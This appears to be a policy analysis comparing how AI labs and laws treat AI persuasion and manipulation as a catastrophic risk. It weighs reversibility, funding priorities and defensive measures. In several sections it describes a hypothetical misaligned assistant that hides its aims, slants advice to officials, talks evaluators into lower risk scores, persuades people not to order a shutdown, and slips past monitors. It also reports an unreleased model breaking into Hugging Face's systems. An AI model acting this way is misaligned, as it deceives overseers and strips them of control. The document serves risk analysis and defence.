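OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. A critical score for persuasion would have stopped development until safeguards lowered it. OpenAI feared that someone could use such a model to control whole countries, obtain secrets and undermine democracy. The AI models that beat champion debaters in 2026 would probably fall between medium and high on this scale, because they were more persuasive than a typical stranger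 but most of their effect on opinion faded.

In choosing the categories, OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Reversibility played no part in the choice. A tripwire marks a step toward a catastrophe, so it can be useful even if people could easily undo that step on its own. For example, the persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering, and an AI might use either to get hold of something far more dangerous than public opinion.

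### The five criteria of April 2025

The second version chose its categories by looking at the harm at the end of the path. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
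3. **Severe.** The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it is bound to follow because they have no feasible way to put things right.

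A footnote cites Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source. Version 1.1, which Meta (2025) had published ten weeks earlier, in February, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The idea behind the fifth criterion soon became common in the industry. In June, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, listed several features that explain why some risks get special rules, including an impact that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible".

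A harm meets the fifth criterion if it happens fast or if nobody can stop or repair it, so reversibility matters only for slow harms. A cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage over a weekend meets the criterion even if engineers have everything running again by the summer. A harm that builds over twenty years meets it only if nobody can stop or repair it.

A persuasion-led takeover is usually slow, so passing or failing would depend on whether people had a "feasible" remedy. If "feasible" means legally possible, they would have one, because the voters in the example could repeal the assistant's powers. If it means that they have a decent chance of succeeding, the answer depends on r, the recovery probability, and could easily be no.

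### Which criterion persuasion failed

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same update. It said that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't say which criterion they failed to meet.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that the fifth criterion must explain OpenAI's decision, because he could find no other technical explanation. This is a reasonable guess, and if he is right, OpenAI directly applied the argument for ranking persuasion lower. But at least two other criteria could also explain the decision.

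One possible reason persuasion failed is severity. OpenAI's sentence about persuasion refers to the definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. The assistant's takeover kills nobody, and the economy might well grow faster under it. The loss of self-government would count only if it later caused such harm. If persuasion failed for this reason, we can't infer from the decision whether OpenAI thinks people could recover from it.

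The other is measurability. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who wasn't authorised to speak publicly and thought the change reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and more "amorphous" than the risk that AI will help someone with a weapon or a cyberattack. Experiments on AI persuasion partly support him. Researchers can measure how far a nine-minute conversation moves someone's opinion, but nobody knows how that relates to an AI's chance of winning over a parliament.

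OpenAI's reasons for tracking AI self-improvement make the fifth criterion less likely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI described the risk as a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in what AI can do, and called it "potentially irremediable". That reads the criterion generously, because faster research doesn't hurt anybody by itself, and the severe harm would come later, by a path that OpenAI admits is hard to predict. On an equally generous reading, persuasion that could put an AI in charge of a government would seem to qualify too. Measurability better distinguishes self-improvement from persuasion, because OpenAI can compare how fast its models improve with how fast they improved in 2024.

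The update also created a second tier, Research Categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. Nuclear and radiological risks moved there. Persuasion as a whole did not, but two research categories include parts of it. Long-range Autonomy includes social engineering that a model carries out during something like a cyberattack, and Undermining Safeguards includes deception. Both concern a model that tricks particular people or systems, so mass persuasion is the part that the update removed entirely.

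OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling where content came from. These measures mainly target people who use AI to manipulate other people. Terms of service wouldn't restrain a misaligned assistant, and labelling its advice as AI-generated wouldn't help voters who already know it comes from an AI.

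### Mowshowitz's objection and the case for OpenAI

Zvi accepts the purpose of the fifth criterion, and thinks we have good reason to leave a harm off the list if we can deal with it after it starts and muddle through. But he objects that persuasion may not be that kind of harm, because the people who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to". He considers it the wrong question to ask whether the harm is irremediable in theory. He thinks the problem starts well below the critical level of the 2023 framework, and that a model at the critical level could presumably convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't critical.

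A model's persuasiveness is a problem for testing as well as for recovery. OpenAI's framework relies on expert judgement alongside automated tests, and a group of company leaders decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything could talk these experts and leaders into a lower score, if they let it argue its case. It couldn't do this with a virus recipe, because whether the recipe works doesn't depend on what the experts believe.

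Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, and to people in authoritarian societies. That may be true, but harm to individuals falls below the threshold OpenAI set for this document unless it happens to thousands of them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised an objection that is harder to answer. She said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of certain risks just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

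There is a good case for what OpenAI did, though. If it releases a model that turns out to be far more persuasive than the tests suggested, it can watch for signs of trouble and change or withdraw the model, and most of the shift in people's opinions should then fade. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in less than a week. But if a model has given a terrorist group a working recipe for a contagious virus, the group will still have the recipe after the model is withdrawn. If a company has a limited number of people who can run demanding tests before a release, it makes sense for them to focus on harms that the company couldn't reverse afterwards.

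A short list also has advantages. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Persuasion is awkward to limit because every good teacher and doctor uses it, and the dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories relied on it too. If a threshold caught helpful as well as harmful persuasion, staff might treat the whole framework as a formality.

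This case is convincing for the persuasion OpenAI could observe in 2025 and for influence campaigns run by people, but it gets weaker as models improve. Withdrawing a model works while the company's staff, its customers and the government all remain free to judge it, and the 2023 framework's critical level described a model that could take that freedom away. It would therefore be sensible to rely on withdrawal while keeping a simple test for when it is about to stop working. A research category for persuasion could have provided that test. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and could bring persuasion back, but it hasn't named a result that would make it do so.

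### What being on the list brings

Events in the summer of 2026 gave a rough idea of how much being on the list matters. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies to test it.

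OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI cited both Astra's score and a recent incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

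The framework would not require a comparable response to a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. OpenAI would presumably still respond if it noticed this ability. But its cyber response was quick partly because it had written down the threshold years earlier and had been testing its models against it.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that models are reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI has described concern monitoring, alignment and security throughout training, and its announcement doesn't mention persuasion.

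### Manipulation returns in a second OpenAI document

OpenAI has also written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document is undated, but it cites a California law signed in September 2025, so it is at least five months newer than the five criteria. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's other list of severe risks does not include manipulation.

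OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For each of those three, it defines three tiers of ability, gives examples of each tier, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It defines no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It also thinks measures such as monitoring after release may suit many manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand.

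These reasons are about measurement and about where safeguards work best. OpenAI doesn't claim here that people could undo the harm, which is some further evidence that measurability was a large factor in how it ranked manipulation in 2025. But preferring to monitor after release in effect assumes the harm is reversible. Monitoring detects a harm once it has begun, so it is an adequate main defence only if people can still stop the harm by then. For that reason, nobody would propose it as the main defence against a model that can design pandemics.

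### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe, large-scale harm. DeepMind kept the threshold in version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 17, 2026, and has also run its own experiments on manipulation.

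Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. DeepMind would still need a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before publicly releasing a model that reached the threshold. The cyber and CBRN thresholds carry the same requirement.

DeepMind considers reversibility when it decides how strongly to protect a model against theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can remove its safeguards. For each threshold, DeepMind recommends a security level based on a scale from RAND and gives its reasons.

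| Ability | Security level | Reason for more security | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The groups that would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | None given | The harm comes more slowly, and social defences are viable |
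| Speeding up AI research | 3 | Theft could impair society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it, perhaps lastingly | The speed-up comes from whole systems, not only from the model |
| Automating AI research | 4 | A thief could quickly reach much greater abilities, perhaps with no effective defence | None given |

DeepMind's reasons for limiting the cost of security against manipulation are close to the argument's second premise, that beliefs can change back. Slow harm leaves time to respond, and a society with working newspapers, courts and opposition parties can respond to propaganda. DeepMind's reasons for cyber are similar, since they also rely on people and their tools adapting. DeepMind stresses how hard it is to build a defence only for CBRN.

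Yet all three get the same security level. For weapons, the difficulty of defence raises the level, but the weakness of the likely thieves brings it back down. So DeepMind accepts something like the premise that manipulation is easier to recover from, but doesn't conclude that it should rank below the other two, at least for security. DeepMind gives the higher levels to AI research, where it does worry about lasting effects.

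DeepMind does cover manipulation less fully than CBRN and misaligned models at lower levels of harm. Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower kind of threshold, meant to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. DeepMind has set one for each of those two risks, but none for manipulation or cyber.

Slowness helps only if correction is faster, because correction has to come before lock-in. Social defences are a better reason, but they work only if the manipulator hasn't already influenced the defenders. If a criminal gang used a stolen model to swing an election, journalists, prosecutors and rival parties would go after it. But the assistant in the example has been advising those same people for years. DeepMind's reasoning is sound for the gang, which is the kind of threat its security levels are meant to stop.

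### Meta and Anthropic

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, adds loss of control to the two domains the policy covered in 2025. Manipulation is still not among the catastrophic risks that the framework manages. Meta may address manipulation elsewhere, since it says the document complements its efforts to prepare for AI's capabilities in other domains.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about persuasion because it judged the ability too poorly understood. Reversibility wasn't part of its explanation. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework six months later, Zvi regretted this partly because the other labs' frameworks had never included it.

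### The law in Europe and California

Companies can change their own frameworks whenever they like, as OpenAI did. The law is harder to change, and in Europe it now requires companies that had no plans to track manipulation to do so.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and companies choose whether to sign it. Earlier that year, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, according to Goldman and Kahn. The final Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's compliance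 document lists the same four because the Code requires them.

The Code also describes what makes a risk systemic. Some characteristics are essential, such as the ability to spread at scale. Six others contribute but aren't required. One of these is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, and others include its speed and its tendency to set off further harms. Companies use this description mainly to look for risks beyond the four the Code names. Manipulation is one of those four, so companies have to assess it however reversible they think it is.

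The Code's definition of manipulation also covers more than mass propaganda. It includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, especially over repeated conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. This fairly describes how the assistant treats parliament. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code. It is still bound by the AI Act, but it didn't commit to the Code's list of four risks.

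California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has a narrower test. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user, and the law does not list manipulation as a separate category.

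Reversibility isn't part of this test. A chemical attack that kills 60 people counts, although humanity would recover from it completely. The assistant's takeover probably doesn't, because it kills nobody and destroys no property, and several years of slanted advice are hard to describe as a single incident. Someone who accepts the first premise, that catastrophes without recovery matter far more, would rank these two cases the other way round. But a legislature needs a line that companies and courts can recognise after the fact, and people can count deaths and dollars much more easily than they can estimate r.

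OpenAI's compliance document, which has to satisfy both laws, shows how they differ. Its general definition of systemic risk uses a California-style threshold (more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses), but its list of risk categories follows the European Code. The list includes manipulation because European rules name it, even though manipulation might never meet the general definition.

### Reversibility as an entry requirement or as one factor

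OpenAI's fifth criterion is a requirement, so it excludes any slow risk that people could feasibly remedy, however likely or large. In the European Code, difficulty of reversal is one factor that can add weight to a risk, and a risk that is easy to reverse can still qualify on other grounds. DeepMind's approach is closer to the Code's because slower harm and social defences affect how much it spends on security, but not whether it has a manipulation threshold.

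The expected-loss formula supports treating reversibility as one factor in ranking risks rather than as an entry requirement. In the earlier example with slow lock-in, people recovered from two thirds of persuasion-led takeovers, but the expected loss was still nearly as large as the kinetic route's. A funder who treated reversibility as a factor would therefore rank the two risks as close to equal. If the funder instead excluded any risk that people would probably recover from, persuasion would get no priority at all.

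An entry requirement also treats nearly identical risks very differently. Suppose a company draws the line at a 50% chance of recovery and compares two takeover routes that each have a 5% chance of happening. One has a 49% chance of recovery and the other 51%. Their expected losses are 2.55% and 2.45%, a negligible difference given how little anyone knows about either number, but only the first route gets thresholds, tests and the power to halt training. Reasonable estimates of r for persuasion could fall almost anywhere, so whether persuasion is on the list would depend on a guess.

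One advantage of entry requirements is that anyone can check whether a company has applied them, if the company says which requirement a risk failed. A list of factors gives the people weighing them more room to reach whatever answer suits them, and it tends to let in more risks than anyone can test for properly. OpenAI didn't say which requirement had decided the matter for persuasion, so outsiders had little way to check its decision.

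A company could keep a short list and still avoid a sharp cutoff by requiring less evidence of irreversibility for easy measures than for burdensome ones. It might require strong evidence before halting a training run, but very little before running a yearly test. DeepMind's exploratory threshold works somewhat like this, and OpenAI's research categories could have worked this way too.

### Rules about misuse and the question of takeover

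Most of the material on manipulation in these documents concerns people who use AI to manipulate others. Google DeepMind classes its manipulation threshold under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. It requires the safety case for manipulation only before an external release, but a misaligned model could start earlier by manipulating the staff who test it and decide whether to release it. DeepMind considers ordinary precautions such as background checks enough to deal with misuse by insiders, but background checks don't protect staff from being manipulated by the model.

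AI companies have separate rules for misaligned AI, which depend little on persuasion. DeepMind starts regular reviews once it can't rule out that a model's stealth and knowledge of its own situation would let it significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model works alone and evades monitoring. The assistant has to hide its aims from its developer for years, so its stealth might trigger either rule. But the rules would put two equally stealthy models at the same level even if one were much more persuasive.

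The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 has a similar gap. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It should catch an assistant that breaks into a ministry's servers, but it may miss one that answers a minister's question by saying that the people calling for an audit are exaggerating. That assistant has used no tool and entered no system without authorisation. Whether its answer counts as an attempt to defeat a safeguard depends on why it gave the answer, and a monitor would have to infer the reason from one reasonable-sounding opinion among millions.

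## The cases for lowering, keeping or raising the priority of persuasion

A funder with another million dollars to give should put it where it would remove the most expected loss, which may not be the largest risk. In the earlier example with slow lock-in, persuasion had an expected loss of 1.67% of the future's value and the kinetic route 1.90%. If the million would remove 3% of the loss from persuasion but only 1% of the loss from the kinetic route, it would save 0.050% of the future's value if spent on persuasion and 0.019% if spent on the kinetic route. It should therefore go to persuasion, even though persuasion is the smaller risk.

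That advantage wouldn't last, because funders tend to pick the best projects first and each further million buys less. The funder should switch once the next million would do more good elsewhere.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that if existential risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to how much each contributes to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes this rule and objects that Ord makes hardly any effort to estimate tractability, although he admits that it is a key parameter.

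The rule holds if every doubling of effort removes the same fraction of a risk. For the next dollar, the earlier product of scale, tractability and neglectedness is then proportional to

k × L / x

where k is tractability, L is the expected loss and x is what people already spend. The best split makes this figure equal for every risk. If k is the same for both routes in the example, persuasion should get 47% of the money. If work on persuasion is twice as tractable, it should get 64%, and if half as tractable, 30%. Going from slow to fast lock-in would raise persuasion's share to 66%, so a factor of two in tractability matters about as much as the speed of lock-in.

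These are shares of what the whole world spends. A single funder should therefore look for the route that is furthest below its share.

### The case for lowering it

When Google DeepMind chose its security levels, it counted slow harm and workable social defences as reasons to spend less on protecting against manipulation. A funder could go further and hold back money for defences against persuasion until there are signs of trouble, while spending now on defences against takeover routes that might give no warning. For example, if a virus appears in forty cities at once, only the masks and vaccine factories that already exist can help in the first weeks.

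Society also has defences against manipulation that it doesn't have against a new virus, such as courts, electoral commissions and newspapers. Taxpayers and readers pay for these whatever AI safety funders do, so another million dollars adds little to what is already spent on them.

This report also argues that work on persuasion could take scarce specialists away from other risks. The concern is greater for people whose skills transfer, such as engineers who design tests of AI models. If a company gives them three weeks before a release, any time they spend testing for persuasion leaves less for pathogens. The concern is smaller for the few people who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory. Moving them to persuasion would waste what they know, but hardly anyone proposes it.

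Few people have published a case for giving persuasion less effort. Barnes came close in 2021 by guessing that the problem was perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failures, but that guess was about its size rather than how much effort it should get. The closest published judgement on effort is from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) covers AI tools that help people get facts right and work together, such as fact-checkers, forecasting systems and negotiation aids. 80,000 Hours rates this work "Sometimes recommended" and tells readers they might do even more good on one of its top problems.

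The rating applies only loosely to defence against persuasion, since a forecasting system doesn't stop anyone from manipulating voters. The rating also has little to do with recoverability. Qureshi's main worries are that the field is immature, that nobody is sure which projects will help, and that some could do harm. She would still like a few hundred more people to join the field.

Qureshi also considers the objection that companies will build these tools anyway because they can sell them, which would strengthen the case for a lower priority. She accepts part of it, but points out that products can arrive long after the technology they need. The mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines was proven by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines came in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Markets also leave gaps. Traders will pay for good financial forecasts, but there is much less money in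 a tool for reasoning about ethics, and perhaps even less in one that shows an AI company's customers how its assistant slants their politics.

This case is weakest where it relies on harm being slow, because people who trust the assistant may not notice the harm at all. A funder who waits for signs of trouble needs to pay for a way to detect them, which is itself work on persuasion.

### The case for keeping it level

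An AI can take any of the three routes only if it is misaligned and free enough to act on its goals, so work that prevents either condition makes all three less likely. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill lists several such approaches. Value-alignment gives the AI good aims, corrigibility makes it accept correction from people, and control stops it from doing harm even if it tries, for instance by having other AI systems check its actions and report to human supervisors. His two supporting approaches are to build AI that would gain little from taking over and to give it attractive alternatives.

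General work has the advantage of reducing the loss from every route. If the cyber route has an expected loss of 1.5%, an invented figure, the total for all three routes is about 5.1%. An alignment project that removes 2% of each route's loss would reduce that total by 0.10 percentage points. A project that works only on persuasion would have to remove 6% of persuasion's loss to match it. Someone who thinks alignment research can reduce the loss from every route has little reason to care how the routes rank.

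Hadshar makes a similar case in *New 80k problem profile* about a related danger, a small group of people using AI to gain unchecked power. She notes that people often work on measures that help against only one version of the threat, and she would like more analysis of measures that help against all of them. She suggests transparency about who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. This would also help against a misaligned assistant, because it could reveal how many ministries depend on one system.

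The ranking is still useful if general work reduces the risk from every route by the same fraction, because the relative risks don't change and funders still have to divide whatever they spend on specific defences.

This report's own argument is that general safety work may also reduce the losses from the three routes unevenly, because several general safeguards depend on a person's decision. People have to act on a control system's reports, and corrigibility protects them only if they want to correct the AI. A persuasive AI that would obey any shutdown order could still persuade people not to give one. Suppose general safety work halves the losses from the cyber and kinetic routes but cuts the loss from persuasion by only a quarter. The loss from the kinetic route then falls to 0.95% and the loss from persuasion to 1.25%, which makes persuasion the largest of the three. This difference matters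 more as general safeguards get better at stopping hacking and violence.

### The case for raising it

Public health researchers count deaths by disease, but they also ask how many people would live longer if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to many diseases. Ord applied this idea to existential risk. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, and a security factor lowers it. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which might not itself end civilisation. He guesses that removing the prospect of such a war could cut this century's existential risk by as much as a tenth, which is more than a percentage point given his estimate of one in six for the total.

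Bales gives the fullest account of how AI persuasion could act as a risk factor. In his polycrisis model, AI causes several harms at once, and they interact to do more damage than they would separately. Disinformation leaves people with false beliefs and makes them distrust reliable sources, so they struggle to agree on what is going wrong or what to do about it. This makes every other problem harder to solve. It also makes a takeover easier, because a divided and confused society is less likely to see it coming or to coordinate against it. The World Economic Forum (2026) similarly judges, without measuring the effect, that false information seems to be the risk that worsens all the others on its list.

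An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Four threats would together destroy half of the future's expected value if nobody responded. Society stops 80% of them until AI persuasion lowers this to 76% by making officials argue longer about whether each threat is real.

| Threat | Loss with no response | Loss when society stops 80% | Loss when society stops 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
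| Engineered pandemics | 15% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| AI takeover by cyberattack or force | 15% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Power grabs by people using AI | 15% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Total | 50% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The extra loss is 2 percentage points, which is more than the 1.67% that persuasion-led takeover contributed directly. A small fall in capacity does this much damage because the losses depend on how often society fails. Going from 80% to 76% raises the failure rate from 20% to 24%, a fifth more. (Adding up the rows slightly overstates both totals, since humanity can lose its future only once.)

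Recoverability matters here too, because a weakened society adds to the other risks only while it stays weak. If it recovers after ten years, and the four threats are spread evenly over a century, the extra loss is only 0.2 percentage points. But advanced AI might arrive during those ten years. If half of the century's danger falls in that decade, the extra loss is 1 point, which brings persuasion's total to 2.67%, well above the kinetic route's 1.90%. People could undo all the damage AI had done to public debate and still suffer a permanent loss if a pandemic struck before they finished.

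A fair comparison would also count this kind of indirect damage from the other routes. Bales thinks AI could weaken society in four ways, three of which don't depend on persuasion. One is exhaustion. Fighting off cyberattacks and biological attacks uses up money and attention, as Covid did in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at the peaks. MacAskill expects that a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would make people less trusting and cooperative. So the kinetic route is also a risk factor, and nobody has measured whether it or persuasion does more indirect damage.

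One reason to raise persuasion's priority is that persuasion that works well is hard to see, so it is less likely than an open attack to provoke regulation that would limit it. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident could encourage careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. An attack that everyone can see may have the same effect.

Who is doing the persuading also matters. Political operatives and chatbots built to keep people talking can damage public debate without any AI seeking power. The risk-factor argument supports work on all AI manipulation. Some of that work, such as removing fake accounts, would do nothing to stop the assistant in the example.

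### Good advice as well as bad persuasion

By the same arithmetic, if good AI advice raised the share of threats that society stops from 80% to 84%, it would remove 2 percentage points of expected loss. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Nearly everyone with power would hate to see AI take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the danger. If he knew that people would come to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, his probability of a takeover would fall by more than half.

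This is one researcher's estimate, and it concerns a world where people's beliefs are already good, which no single project would produce. But if Finnveden is even roughly right, better judgement would help more than most defences against a particular route to takeover.

MacAskill thinks the benefits of AI for reasoning and decisions could well exceed the costs. He guesses that society is more likely to fail by relying on AI advice too little than too much. If so, a campaign that taught people to distrust all AI could leave them worse off even if it protected them from the assistant. Measures that help people tell good advisers from bad ones avoid this problem. MacAskill suggests an independent agency that would rate AI models on whether they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. Finnveden would test how well people answer questions on a subject after discussing related topics with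 an AI. If they do systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them.

Hadshar also thinks that losing the ability to understand events and coordinate may have an "early-ish point of no return", after which "we're probably going to lose all of the other games, too". This contradicts the idea that persuasion is the recoverable route. But she presents this loss as a possibility, and says she found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen or how to stop it.

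### What people have to build beforehand

People's ability to recover from a takeover won by persuasion may be a reason to give persuasion lower priority, but work on it can wait only if people could still build the remedies later. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says that we could leave many of the problems raised by advanced AI, but not all of them, for aligned superintelligence to solve. We couldn't leave a persuasion-led takeover until then, because the AI that people trusted most would be the one causing it.

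"Later" may also come quickly. MacAskill asks us to imagine the last century's technology arriving in ten years while people think and hold meetings at their usual speed. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that with 24 hours instead of 13 days, he and the others involved would probably have taken much riskier actions. If a parliament needed four years to notice a problem and pass a law, an AI might have built its robots by then.

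The table sorts measures by when people have to put them in place. The sorting is this report's own.

| Measure | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| News sources and advisers that don't depend on the AI | Before | Afterwards, the AI can discredit newcomers or deny them licences |
| An archive of the AI's past answers | Before | Nobody can collect old answers from an AI that controls the record |
| Checks on AI in government and the armed forces | Before | The officials who would impose them already rely on the AI |
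| Legal authority and physical means to shut the AI down | Before | The AI's supporters would have to grant them |
| Inquiries and prosecutions | After | They need evidence, which the archive can preserve |
| Retraining officials and reforming institutions | After | The people who would do it are still alive |
| Helping citizens reconsider what they believe | After | Much of the AI's influence should fade once it falls silent |

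Researchers have proposed several versions of the early measures. Finnveden wants independent evaluators to publish reports on AI systems' truthfulness, including whether an AI tells different audiences contradictory things. That test could catch the assistant if it told officials that audits were useless and told lonely users that audits were cruel. In Forethought's *Project ideas*, he also recommends developing laws against bad persuasion. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that military AI need several independent authorisations before any extreme action.

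Political support for these measures may be easiest to win early. Finnveden observes that people who believe they are right will expect a reliable new method of finding the truth to support them, so they may welcome it at first and oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. A truthfulness auditor founded today could get votes from every party. If parliament founded it after half the country had come to love the assistant, that half would see it as a way for the other half to attack them. Finnveden also expects poor judgement to reinforce itself, because people who reason badly have trouble recognising which methods would help.

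None of this puts persuasion ahead of pandemics, which also need preparation. But the measures in the upper half of the table are urgent for a funder even if persuasion as a whole ranks second or third.

### How neglected and how tractable the work is

There is no good count of the money or staff that go to AI manipulation compared with cyber and biological risks. The available figures cover different periods and mostly use other categories for grants.

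Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave $409 million for AI safety in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin groups this money by funder, not by threat. It lists the priorities of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme as biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. Manipulation could fall under the last two, but it isn't listed separately, as biological and cyber threats are.

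Other lists are similar. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity, but it doesn't divide the AI share by route to takeover. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, which is the closest of the four to persuasion.

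The clearest figures for funding work on manipulation come from Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The charity gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for manipulation tests that the EU's AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began in August. The office had a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity. Sammy Martin, who announced the grants, had doubted in 2024 that AI could convert whole populations without a coercive state's help. He now thinks manipulation could become a serious risk as people rely on more capable systems to make decisions.

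These figures suggest that the work is neglected, and researchers have the same impression. Qureshi found only a handful of projects building the tools she describes. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says security concerns have centred on weapons information and loss of control, and argues that large-scale manipulation "may be equally disruptive". But the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Governments and companies spend far more on cybersecurity and biodefence than charities do, and disinformation by people is already an established field of research. Work on an AI that manipulates people for its own ends is a small part of this wider body of work.

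Neglect is a reason to prioritize work on persuasion only if that work can succeed, and there is some evidence that it can. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, so an inexpensive test led to a large change. But Gemini was following bad instructions, and a model with its own aims might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

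*Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (Steinhardt, 2026) makes the most direct case for more work. Steinhardt defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions. He admits that testing for threats to it is technically hard, but he sees unusual political will. Child safety advocates were the main group that blocked a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the US, and he expects them to support independent testing of AI systems. The institutions that do this testing could later protect adults from more capable AI.

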